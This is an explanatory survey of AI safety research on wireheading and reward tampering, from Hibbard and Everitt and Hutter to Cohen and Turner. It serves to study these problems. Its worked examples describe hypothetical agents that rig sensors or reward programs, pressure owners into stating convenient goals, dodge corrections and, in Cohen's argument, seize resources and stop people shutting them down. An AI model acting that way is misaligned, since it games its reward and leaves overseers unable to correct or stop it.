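In Hibbard's other example, the goal is about a variable s that the agent observes directly through its only reading. The variable keeps its value for four steps at a time and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 if it correctly guesses the value s will have one step later. It can be certain at three steps out of four and has an even chance at the other, so it scores (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 on average. If it keeps the override on, it loses track of s and averages 0.5.

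The designer's description of the target is "the environment variable that is observed". Hibbard intends this to match s, and his agent can tell s apart from the reading because the reading returns to its old value after a brief override. But suppose the matching went wrong and attached the description to the reading itself. The agent could then turn the override on and make the reading copy its last guess:

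| What the description attaches to | Average score with honest readings | Average score with the override on |
|---|---|---|
| The variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The reading | 0.875 | 1 |

The agent has the same model and planning skill in both rows. Its utility function is also still model-based, since the reading is part of the model. A paperclip machine with an electronic counter above its tray could go wrong in the same way. "The number of clips on the counter" could refer to the clips being counted or to the digits displayed, and a machine that maximised the digits would rewire the counter.

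The same mistake can happen with any description. Hibbard accepts that a description might match nothing in the learned model, or several things, and that the agent would then fail or have to keep searching. He expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough to write descriptions that work, using text, images, sounds or almost anything else. He assumes that a matching algorithm exists but doesn't supply one. He also says that he argues from examples and doesn't prove a result about a broad class of agents.

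### Treating reward as evidence

Dewey's answer to the difficulty of writing U by hand was the value learner. This agent starts out uncertain about its utility function and learns it from whatever its designer has defined as evidence. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* describes this design as a distribution over utility functions that the agent updates using its interaction history. That history includes the agent's own actions, so the agent may be able to influence what it learns.

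For example, suppose a machine thinks its owner is equally likely to want paperclips or staples, and it treats what she tells it as conclusive. In a shift, it can make 110 clips or 1,000 staples, and each item is worth 1 if it is the kind she wants. If the machine asks her, it expects a value of 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 555. If it pressures her into saying "staples" regardless of what she wants, it expects 1,000. Armstrong calls this kind of problem motivated value selection, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

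Everitt and Hutter designed value reinforcement learning to keep the convenience of rewards without the incentive to wirehead. In their model, a person with the true utility function looks at the state of the world and gives a reward equal to its utility. The reward passes through a sensor that the agent may have altered, and the agent sees only the sensor's output. It therefore needs two sets of beliefs: B predicts the reward the agent will see, and C describes what the true utility function might be, and so what reward an unaltered sensor would deliver.

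Treating reward as evidence doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. After seeing a reward r in a state s, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign r to s, so its expected utility equals its expected reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, this agent values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does.

The restriction is their main condition. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that the action might lead to and every reward r,

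B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Take their chess program, which thinks there is a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. With an honest sensor, B and C both assign probability 1/3 to a reward of 1 after a loss. If the program fixes the sensor at 1, B assigns probability 1 to that reward and C still assigns 1/3. The two no longer match, so the program may not take the action. Among the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

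V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵤ C(u) × u(s)

The formula no longer contains the reward. The condition also implies the earlier requirement on the agent's expected beliefs about its goal, which Everitt and Hutter adapt from Armstrong's "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, and it has no reason to resist learning, as it might if it judged the future only by its current guess about the goal.

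The designer only needs to be able to ask the agent for the two probabilities, and doesn't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or read the agent's internal states. Everitt and Hutter suggest making C agree with B initially by taking a few situations in which the designer is sure the sensor is accurate, and solving for the beliefs about utility that would produce the predicted rewards.

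They tested this in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. A reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported 3, the highest possible reward. The restricted agent recovered C accurately from two well-chosen honest states, and under most parameter settings its permitted actions led only to states with an honest sensor. Both agents acted once and could go directly to any state, so this was a very simple test. The theory itself also covers only a single action and a single reward.

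The condition is also very strict. It rules out any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a state where B and C differ. Since a factory sensor might jam whatever the machine does, applying the condition literally could leave a real machine with no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists, and they leave open whether the condition could be relaxed to hold on average.

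The condition can also allow some tampering. In a neutral chess position, the reward is 0 whether losing is worth 1 or −1, so jamming the sensor at 0 doesn't violate the condition. The program gains nothing from this but could still do it by accident.

### A hypothesis that rewards can't refute

One of the utility functions the agent considers may value the sensor's output. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function always agrees with the observed reward, whether or not the agent has deluded itself. They suggest that its prior probability may be too small to matter.

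A small prior might not be enough if the sensor sometimes fails by accident. Suppose the paperclip machine receives one point for each clip shown on the counter. It assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that its owner values clips in the tray, and 1% to the hypothesis that she values the number on the display. While the counter works, both hypotheses predict the same points, so the machine could run for years without changing these probabilities.

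Then the counter sticks and shows 101 when there are 100 clips in the tray, and the machine receives 101 points. Everitt and Hutter's updating rule eliminates the tray hypothesis, which implied exactly 100 points, so the probability of the display hypothesis rises from 1% to 100%. If the designer had allowed a one in 1,000 chance of this error under the tray hypothesis, the probability of the display hypothesis would still rise to 1 / (1 + 99 × 0.001), or about 91%.

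Once the machine is certain that the display is what matters, the condition no longer protects the counter. If the machine sets the display to its maximum, B and C both predict the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter's theory excludes this case by assuming that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The machine could avoid the false conclusion if it knew how a faulty counter distorts the reward, but Everitt and Hutter fear the distortion would be too hard to define in most contexts.

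They also tentatively suggest limiting the agent to utility functions that apply the same rule to every small patch of its representation of the world and add up the results. If the representation has a million patches worth at most 1 each, and the display affects only ten of them, tampering with the display can't change the total by more than ten. This approach requires a representation laid out roughly like the world, and an owner who cares about every place equally. It also doesn't ensure that the rule rewards clips. If the rule gives points for a display that reads 999, the machine could score highly by filling the world with such displays.

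### Judging plans by the current reward function

In many systems, the reward comes from a program that people can update. A standard agent adds up the rewards that it expects this program to give at each future step, including any changes to the program. Everitt and colleagues examine an older alternative, current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent scores all the states it predicts with the reward function it has at the time of planning:

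Standard agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Current-reward-function agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state at a future step t, Θₜ is the program's settings at that step, and Θₖ is the settings at the present step k. The agent scores predicted states using the present settings, so no future change to the settings can raise its score directly.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward program initially pays 1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles let the agent flip the settings itself. With one rock and one diamond available, the possible results have these rewards per step:

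| Settings | Rock only | Diamond only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: rock 1, diamond −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After the user's correction: rock −1, diamond 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the agent's tampering: rock 1, diamond 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The standard agent changes the diamond setting to 1 and collects both objects, for a reward of 2 per step. An agent that judges plans by the initial settings scores this one at 0 and delivering the rock alone at 1, so it has no reason to tamper with the settings to collect both.

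Whether the agent lets the user correct its initial settings depends on how it predicts its own behaviour. One version predicts that it would collect the diamond after the correction, which scores −1 under the initial settings, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. This agent reasons like the realistic chess program, which keeps its utility function even when its owners want to change it.

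The other version plans as if it would keep following the initial settings even if they changed. Its plan gains nothing from avoiding the user or stepping on the settings tiles, so it walks over the user's tile on its way, receives the correction and then collects diamonds. The ignorant chess program had the same blind spot, but here it is useful because it lets people correct the agent. However, this agent won't protect its reward function from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes.

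They identify three assumptions behind these results:

- The reward function is private, so changing it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. This excludes cases like the paperclip maximiser that changed its goal to reassure its programmers.
- The reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, an agent that anticipates changes might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
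- The reward at each step depends only on the state of the world, and not on the settings of the reward function at that step.

An agent that ignores future changes needs only the first and third assumptions. But like the realistic chess program, neither version is protected against a reward function that measures the wrong thing, such as the number on the paperclip counter. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the input as a separate problem, and leave open how to specify a good reward function.

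They also describe agents that plan for corrections instead of ignoring them. A direct learner tries to optimise the reward function the user intends, and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's information is reliable. A counterfactual agent works out what the settings would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe routine, such as walking to the user and staying there, and optimises the reward function those settings would give. Tampering with the actual settings doesn't change that reward function.

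Both agents still want information, and they might get it in unpleasant ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The direct learner also ignores any correction it considers uninformative, and its judgement depends on the designer's assumptions about how users behave. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent ignore the effects of future changes to its learning process, so that it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it causes trouble.

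### When the model's categories change

A goal about paperclips has to refer to something in the machine's model of the world, and the machine may later replace that model. Suppose the first model has a variable for the number of clips in the tray, and the utility function depends on that variable. The machine then learns a more accurate model that describes the factory as arrangements of iron atoms. No variable in the new model counts clips, so the old utility function can't be computed from it.

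Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of basic states or entities a model uses to describe the world. He argues that an agent needs a well-defined procedure for carrying its goal over to a new ontology, and explores methods that match states in the old and new models by how similarly they behave.

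If the matching is uncertain, the machine can average utility over the possible matches. For example, if an arrangement of atoms corresponds to the old state "400 clips" with probability 0.7 and to "380 clips" with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 380 = 394.

A poor method of matching states could bring the shortcut back. If the machine matches states only by what the camera would show, an empty tray behind a photograph of a full one would match the old state "full tray" and receive its utility. Comparing how the states respond to actions as well would work better. Taking ten clips from a full tray changes the camera's picture, but reaching into the empty tray behind the photograph does not. A fake that responded correctly to every action the machine could take would still match "full tray".

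The new model may also make distinctions that the old one didn't. If the old model had a single category for steel clips and painted plastic ones, both kinds match it equally well, and the machine can't recover from it which kind the designer wanted. The machine also shouldn't choose the translation that gives the highest count, since that would be wishful thinking about what "paperclip" means.

### Pointing to what somebody means

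A designer who can't define paperclips might tell the machine to make whatever its owner means by the word. In *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), Abram Demski discusses how to make an agent's goal refer indirectly to human values without giving the agent a reason to manipulate the people who hold them. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser has no reason to tamper with a reward signal, because it evaluates futures with its own utility function. But if that function scores futures by whether the owner approves of them, the machine could do well by manipulating the owner. *Embedded Agency*, which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, raises the same concern about systems that learn their goals from human feedback.

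The machine could instead judge every plan by what the owner approves of now, much as the current-reward-function agent uses its present settings. It would then gain nothing by persuading her to admire an empty tray. But it would keep any mistakes in her present views and need to predict her opinion of situations she has never thought about.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why asking for the owner's opinion may not be enough. People care about things in the world, not only about their own estimates of them. The owner wants paperclips to exist in a warehouse she will never visit. So the thing she values is a hidden variable in her mental model, and the machine has to find out what, if anything, corresponds to it in its own model. Sometimes nothing does, as when someone wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be content but the machine has an accurate model, which contains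 no ghosts.

An obvious approach is to teach the machine what to value using labelled training data. Soares discusses this approach and its open problems in *The Value Learning Problem*. One of Everitt and Hutter's open questions, taken from his work, is whether their agent can handle ontology identification, the problem of finding the things its goal refers to within its model of the world.

How the designer produces the labels can determine which variable fits them best. Suppose she labels 1,000 recorded situations with the number of paperclips in the tray, and the counter's display is wrong in five of them. If she counts the clips by hand, the variable for clips in the tray fits all 1,000 labels and the variable for the display fits 995. If she copies the labels from the counter, the fits are reversed, and a procedure that picked the best-fitting variable would attach "paperclip" to the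 digits on the counter.

Counting the clips by hand works only if someone can check the tray without relying on the counter's reading. If the clips are in a sealed warehouse and every label comes from the instruments, the labels can't distinguish a goal about the clips from a goal about the readings. Something else would have to make the machine prefer the clips, such as a bias toward simpler concepts, and training may or may not provide it.

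## Plans that exploit mistakes in the model

Suppose the designer succeeds in making "paperclips" in the machine's utility function refer to the clips in the tray. The machine won't forge its camera's pictures or overwrite its count. It can still choose a plan that produces far fewer clips than it expects, because its model contains mistakes and a search for the best plan tends to favour plans whose results the model overestimates.

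Say the machine compares 1,000 ways of setting up the press. All of them would in fact produce 100 clips per shift, but the machine doesn't know this. Its model predicts each setup's output separately, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of the scores therefore fall between 80 and 120. The highest of 1,000 such scores lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

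Expected score of the chosen plan = 100 + 3.24 × 20 ≈ 165

Expected output of the chosen plan = 100

Before the machine chose, no plan's score was more likely to be too high than too low. But the machine picked the plan with the highest score, and in this example only an error can make a score high.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, gave the effect its name and warned decision analysts that the resulting disappointment may be substantial. *Optimizer’s curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their smallest example, in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option then has an average score of 0.85. The gap grows with the number of plans, though more and more slowly:

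| Plans compared | Average score of the best-looking plan | Clips it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 100 |
| 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 100 |

Searching is usually still worthwhile because real plans differ. If the true outputs also vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best-looking of 1,000 plans scores about 192 and delivers about 146. That is 46 clips fewer than predicted, but 46 more than a randomly chosen setup would make on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in a correction to their paper, but confirmed that the shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart. When one option is much better than the rest, it usually wins whatever the errors are, so the fact that it won is only weak evidence about its own error.

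### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each score with what the machine knew before it calculated the score. If true outputs vary around 100 with a standard deviation of T, and the errors have a standard deviation of E, then

Corrected score = 100 + T² / (T² + E²) × (score − 100)

With T and E both at 20, the fraction is one half and the correction turns 192 into 146, which is what the plan delivers on average. In the original example T is 0, so the correction turns every score into 100. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a similar article appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and that both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis can estimate T from the scores. If the machine knows that its errors have a standard deviation of 20, and the 1,000 scores also have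 a standard deviation of 20, it can infer that the true outputs hardly differ.

The correction changes the machine's choice only when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar setup scores 150 with an error of 10, and a strange one scores 180 with an error of 40. With T at 20, the corrected scores are 140 and 116, so the machine runs the familiar setup.

By the law of iterated expectations, a machine that always scored plans this way, with the right values of T and E, would not be disappointed on average. The law doesn't apply to the raw scores because they ignore what the machine could have known about its own errors. But if the machine is wrong about those errors, it can still expect too much from a plan. If it believes that the strange setup's error is 10 when it is really 40, the setup gets a corrected score of 164 and the machine chooses it. A wide search will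 find many plans whose errors the machine underestimates.

### An honest mistake or a shortcut

A machine that runs the plan scored at 165 is not wireheading, because it expects the plan to make 165 real clips. That expectation is wrong, and when the machine counts 100 clips at the end of the shift, it has a reason to improve its model. A machine that overwrites its count to get a high count gets what it expects, so the result gives it no such reason.

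How quickly the evidence helps depends on what the machine learns from it. If it corrects only the score of the setup it has just tried, it will move on to the runner-up, which it scores at about 159 clips, and get 100 again. About half of the 1,000 setups have scores above 100, so this could go on for some 500 shifts. If it learns that its top-scored setups tend to produce fewer clips than predicted, it can lower all its high scores after a few shifts. The evidence comes too late if the plan wrecks the press, and it may never come if the clips go to a warehouse that nobody visits.

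The distinction is less clear when the machine knows about the mistake and plans with the faulty model anyway. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a LessWrong post, describes this possibility, starting with an example from chess. Two programs playing each other sometimes both estimate that they have a small advantage, because each steers towards positions it rates highly and their ratings aren't exact opposites. Similarly, a deep search may find a solution that works only in the searcher's model. An agent can defend itself by including its own search in the model and learning which predictions hold up under it. But according to the post, an agent may go on choosing whatever its model rewards even when the model contains the knowledge of how it differs from the real world.

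In the post's example, an AI's model contains a false belief that forbidden actions, such as deceiving people, lead to a state with a very negative reward. The AI has enough data about its own training to know that this never happened. When it considers correcting the belief, it uses the uncorrected model to predict the result. In this prediction, the corrected AI takes forbidden actions and ends up in the terrible state, so the AI leaves the belief alone. A planner predicts no benefit from correcting a false belief that it treats as certain. The paperclip machine with an unreadable entry for its wire did choose a repair, but its model treated the entry as uncertain.

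A paperclip machine's planner might predict a million clips from a plan that, according to the machine's records, has failed every time. If the machine runs the plan again because the prediction is so high, its goal is in effect to maximise its own estimate of clips. A reader of the post asked whether an AI with an extremely detailed model might see no relevant difference between the model and the world, and be satisfied with arranging things in the model. The post's author found this plausible but replied that such an AI might still act in the real world, for instance to get more computing power.

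### A controller trained inside a model of a game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed that optimising behaviour in a learned model of a video game can select behaviour that the model overrates. The game was a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when a player averages more than 750 time steps over 100 consecutive games.

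Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two neural networks on them. One compressed each picture into 64 numbers. The other, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next compressed picture and whether the player would die. Together they formed an imitation of the game, and a small controller with 1,088 parameters learned to play entirely inside it. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and favoured those that survived longest.

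In early experiments, the algorithm found a controller whose movements sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements could make it vanish. Neither effect is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as optimising "against the quirks of a neural network".

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model is only approximate, so a controller can do well by visiting situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They had also given the controller access to the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model makes its predictions. They compare this to letting a player see the game engine's memory, and say it helped the controller find ways to manipulate the game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, suggests that this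 weakness may be why many earlier researchers trained models of games but didn't fully replace the games with them.

Their remedy was to add randomness. The network predicts a range of possible next pictures, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the imitation picks among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game, with these average scores:

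| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with a nearly perfect score inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the imitation was harder than the real game, and the controller that survived in it scored well above 820, the best score on the public leaderboard. At 1.30, the imitation was so hard that the controller learned less, though it played more consistently.

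Selection played little part in the result at 0.10, however. At that temperature the monsters didn't fire no matter what the controller did, so nearly any controller would have scored close to the maximum. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of the role of selection, because the algorithm had to find the movements that produced them.

The controller also differs from the mistaken paperclip machine in that it didn't search over plans or expect to survive in the real game. The training procedure did the searching, scoring controllers by their survival in the imitation. So the experiment confirms that searching against a faulty model selects for whatever exploits the model's faults, whether an agent is searching for plans or a training algorithm is searching for agents.

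### Making the model harder to exploit

Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature in the table only because they tested every controller in the real game. The temperature that produced the highest score inside the model produced the lowest score in the real game. Adding randomness made the exploits harder to find, but scores inside the model weren't enough to determine how much randomness was needed.

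For harder tasks, they propose repeating a cycle in which the controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains in the improved model. This helps correct the mistakes that the controller exploits. If it relies on fireballs vanishing, for example, the new recordings will soon include fireballs that stay. But the machine has to try its bad plans in reality, which is harmless in a game but might not be in a factory.

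Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the model is. Ha and Schmidhuber say that Bayesian models, which supply such estimates, help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem. A simple way to get an estimate is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately to predict the same thing. If five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation of their average's error is 20 / √5, or about 9. The best-looking of 1,000 equal setups then appears worth 129 clips instead of 165.

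But models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If all five share half of their error variance, the best-looking setup still appears to be worth 150, and adding any number of models would lower this only to 146.

The machine can also score each plan by the lowest of the five models' predictions. Suppose the models predict between 112 and 120 clips for a familiar setup and between 70 and 260 for a strange one. The machine runs the familiar setup, because 112 is higher than 70. This rule will reject some strange setups that really would have made 260 clips. It also doesn't protect against plans that all five models overrate. Plans on which the models disagree now score badly, so the overrated plans that still score well are mostly ones that every model overrates.

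### When one part of the agent optimises another's output

So far the machine has run a single search with a single aim. Armstrong suggests in *Superintelligence and wireheading* that even an agent with a utility function over states of the world may wirehead if one of its parts becomes much more capable than the rest. He divides an agent into five modules:

- I interprets evidence and estimates the state of the world.
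- S suggests plans.
- P predicts the outcome of each plan.
- V calculates the value of the predicted outcome.
- D makes the decision, normally by picking the plan that V rates highest.

More computing power might make a module's rules of thumb fail. For instance, if P has a rough model of what a human is, a more powerful P might find humans everywhere and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. Armstrong thinks this would usually make the AI useless but harmless. The AI would be dangerous if V's ratings became essentially random while the other modules stayed competent, which he says could be considered a form of wireheading.

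He is more worried that a module might become excellent at pursuing its task, as if it were an agent itself. D's task is to pick plans that V rates highly. If D learned to predict V's ratings, it might choose actions that lead V to give inflated ratings later, or even actions that rewire V. It would then have a reason to protect the altered V. D would be pursuing a goal about ratings, even though nobody gave the whole agent such a goal.

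A commenter asked why anyone would train D to improve the ratings of future decisions instead of the quality of the present one. The commenter didn't see how the problem would arise even if D had to search hard for a good action. The commenter also argued that nothing would lead modules S, P and I to seek more resources, because each only has to solve the search or prediction problem in front of it, and V would still have to approve any plan to acquire resources. The commenter agreed that replacing one module with a stronger one could cause bad behaviour, but regarded this as a general weakness of machine learning systems, not as wireheading.

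The disagreement depends on whether D maximises the rating of its present decision or the total of the ratings it will receive. Suppose D, in the paperclip factory, can either repair the model or rewire V to rate every later plan at 1,000,000. The intact V rates the repair at 110, because it leads to 110 clips, and the rewiring at 0, because it stops the press for a shift and nobody will make clips afterwards. If D maximises the rating of its present decision, it picks the repair. If it maximises the total over two shifts, it compares about 220 with 1,000,000 and picks the rewiring.

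The commenter is therefore right about a D that only compares today's plans by today's ratings. Armstrong's scenario needs a D that keeps an aim across decisions, and he doesn't explain where that aim would come from. One possible source is a training process that rewards D for the ratings it collects over many decisions. Armstrong concludes only that the risk depends on the design and that good design should avoid it. The commenter also accepted that many systems without reinforcement learning have real and important analogues of wireheading, but thought a productive discussion would need much more precision.

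### Searching for whatever an evaluator rates highest

A D that never rewires V can still pick plans that V overrates. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that this makes a family of designs unworkable. In these designs, one part of the system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, the actor aims for a high estimate rather than for diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that make the grader overestimate.

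In reply to a reader, Turner stressed that the argument doesn't involve physical tampering. The grader can be a mathematical function that exists only in the agent's planning, as V might be. An actor that wants high values of the function will look for inputs on which the function is wrong.

The first example understates the problem because its errors are normally distributed, so even a search through a million plans raised the best score only to 197. Suppose instead that a fault in the grader gives one plan in a million a score of 1,000,000, even though the plan produces nothing. A search through 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A search through 10 million will almost certainly find one and choose it over every plan that works. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 10 million seven-step plans.

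Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly and uses its evaluations as a tool. Such an agent wouldn't go through every possible plan. He says he usually considers three plans at most, and that most of the effort goes into deciding what to think about. An agent that understands its own weaknesses would try to avoid plans that fool its evaluations, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds.

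One commenter explained, in terms of program code, that an agent searching through all plans predicts what would happen if it carried out plan X, but not what would happen if it generated its plans by method Y. If it did, it would predict that an exhaustive search will return a plan that it wrongly rates highly, and it would choose another method. A paperclip maximiser can also reason this way because its goal is clips rather than high grades, whereas an actor whose only goal is high grades has no reason to give up the exhaustive search.

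One reader objected that refusing to build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans would help only if planning turned out to be useless, or if everyone could be persuaded not to build them. Otherwise, the reader argued, researchers would have to find a safe way to get the benefits of planning. Turner replied that he wanted to avoid only designs in which the agent's aim is the grade, not planning in general.

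Another reader expected that, in a fair economic contest, an AI that searches for the best plan would beat one that doesn't. Turner expected the opposite, because an exhaustive searcher wastes effort finding plans that would fool it and defending itself against them. The reader replied that an agent that rules out some plans is still looking for the best of the rest, and may still find a harmful one among them. Turner accepted that this risk exists but thought its size was what mattered.

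The strongest counterexample in the thread is that people fall for scams, join cults and invent harmful ideologies, even though they consider few plans and care about things in the world. Turner first attributed most of this to people who deliberately design ideas to win converts. The reader answered that many such ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but he maintained that an agent that stumbles on such ideas is in a better position than one that looks for them.

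Another commenter thought the argument misdescribed how useful AI would work. Predictions about the distant future are so uncertain, the commenter said, that always taking the top-scoring plan amounts to selecting noise. A practical system would use something closer to softmax, which picks plans at random but favours higher scores. This reduces the effect of small errors, but at a typical setting softmax would still almost always choose a plan with a faulty score of 1,000,000 over one with an accurate score of 110.

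Turner and Baker's case is convincing against an agent that wants high grades, and it makes exhaustive search look dangerous even for an agent that wants clips. But it doesn't show how to produce an agent that cares about the clips themselves. The essay's example of such caring is a child whose mother makes him care about working hard, instead of about what she would judge to be hard work. One reader asked how anyone would do this, and added that the question was "not entirely rhetorical". Turner answered a similar question by pointing to another of his essays, which describes how training might produce an agent that values diamonds.

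## What training by reward teaches an agent to want

A designer who trains an agent by reward writes a rule that gives out rewards and an algorithm that adjusts the agent after each one. She doesn't specify the agent's goal, so it ends up with whatever aims those adjustments produce. An agent that aims at reward will take the shortcuts open to a reward maximiser, but one that aims at the paperclips that earned it the rewards will refuse them.

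In a 2022 article in AI Magazine, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent trained by reward would probably interfere with the process that delivers its reward. Alex Turner argued the same year that training usually doesn't produce an agent that aims at reward.

### The box and the camera

Cohen explains his side at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter give a shorter version in an article republished by The Decoder. They imagine a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. Because the box is always right, a bad measure of what people want can't explain what follows.

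The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward. After some experience, two hypotheses fit everything that has happened:

- Reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is further from the agent.
- Reward equals the number the camera sees. He calls this the proximal model.

The agent can find out which model is right by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper has a 1 written on it, the agent receives a reward of 1, so the distal model is false. From then on, it works to keep a high number in front of the camera. The paperclip machine drew a similar conclusion when its counter accidentally stuck at 101, but this agent sets up the test itself.

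The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information it can use.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. The test costs little.
5. Some course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward, and it can find one.
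6. An agent much more capable than people would beat them in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test and then interfere with its reward. The last two make the interference a catastrophe.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the third and fourth assumptions. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.6, and the paper would keep the camera's reading at 1 with nobody removing it. The agent gives probability p to the proximal model and cares equally about the next T steps. If the proximal model is true, the paper gains 0.4 per step. If it is false, the agent loses at most 0.6, on the single step before it takes the paper away. So the test is worth running if

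p × 0.4 × T > (1 − p) × 0.6

An agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it runs the test if it thinks the proximal model has more than a 0.15% chance of being correct. With five steps ahead, the threshold is 23%. An agent that put the chance at one in a billion would run the test only if it cared about the next 1.5 billion steps.

Cohen thinks some agents would give the proximal model a tiny probability. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis in which a computer on some planet is simulating the chess game, so the program would never look for a way to tell the two apart. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world must already understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little to what it knows.

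One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper a few times during training and somehow telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if people did this by pressing a button, the agent could add a clause to the proximal model, so that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. He said enough such clauses might make the model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like somebody to investigate this.

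Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent becomes dangerous because it can always make its future reward a little more certain. More energy would help it guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, but people need some of that energy to grow food. The interviewers objected that an agent this clever could more easily overwrite its own reward in memory. Cohen answered that an agent that did only this would expect someone to shut it down the next day, so it would still have to stop people from doing so. How far it would go depends on how patient it is and how risky its defences are, as the earlier calculation about wireheaded machines showed.

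Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent is an exception, because the test uses up too much of the time it cares about. He adds that an agent rewarded for the next hour might break the clock, so designers should ask how long that would take as well as how long it would take to seize power. He has also proposed a design meant to make the fifth assumption false. The agent and the person who rewards it share a sealed room, the agent can only display text, and it cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might still flatter or mislead her, but it would gain nothing from what she does after she leaves.

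### Reward as something that shapes the agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes reward as something that happens to an agent during training and changes how it will act. He gives the example of going for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person had such thoughts and they helped lead to the bite.

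The same is true of the algorithms he mainly has in mind, called policy gradient methods. In their simplest form, they adjust a neural network after each action by

change in θ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) for the probability that it takes action a in situation s, and α for a small step size. The last factor is the direction of adjustment that makes the action more likely, and the reward r only sets how far the adjustment goes. The network may never receive r as an input, and the formula does not require it to predict r or prefer a high reward.

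Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network has been processing rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens whatever it does with those. Once the robot is clever enough to understand the button, it can predict that pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in bins. A robot that cares about tidying therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as the realistic chess program has a reason not to install "return 1".

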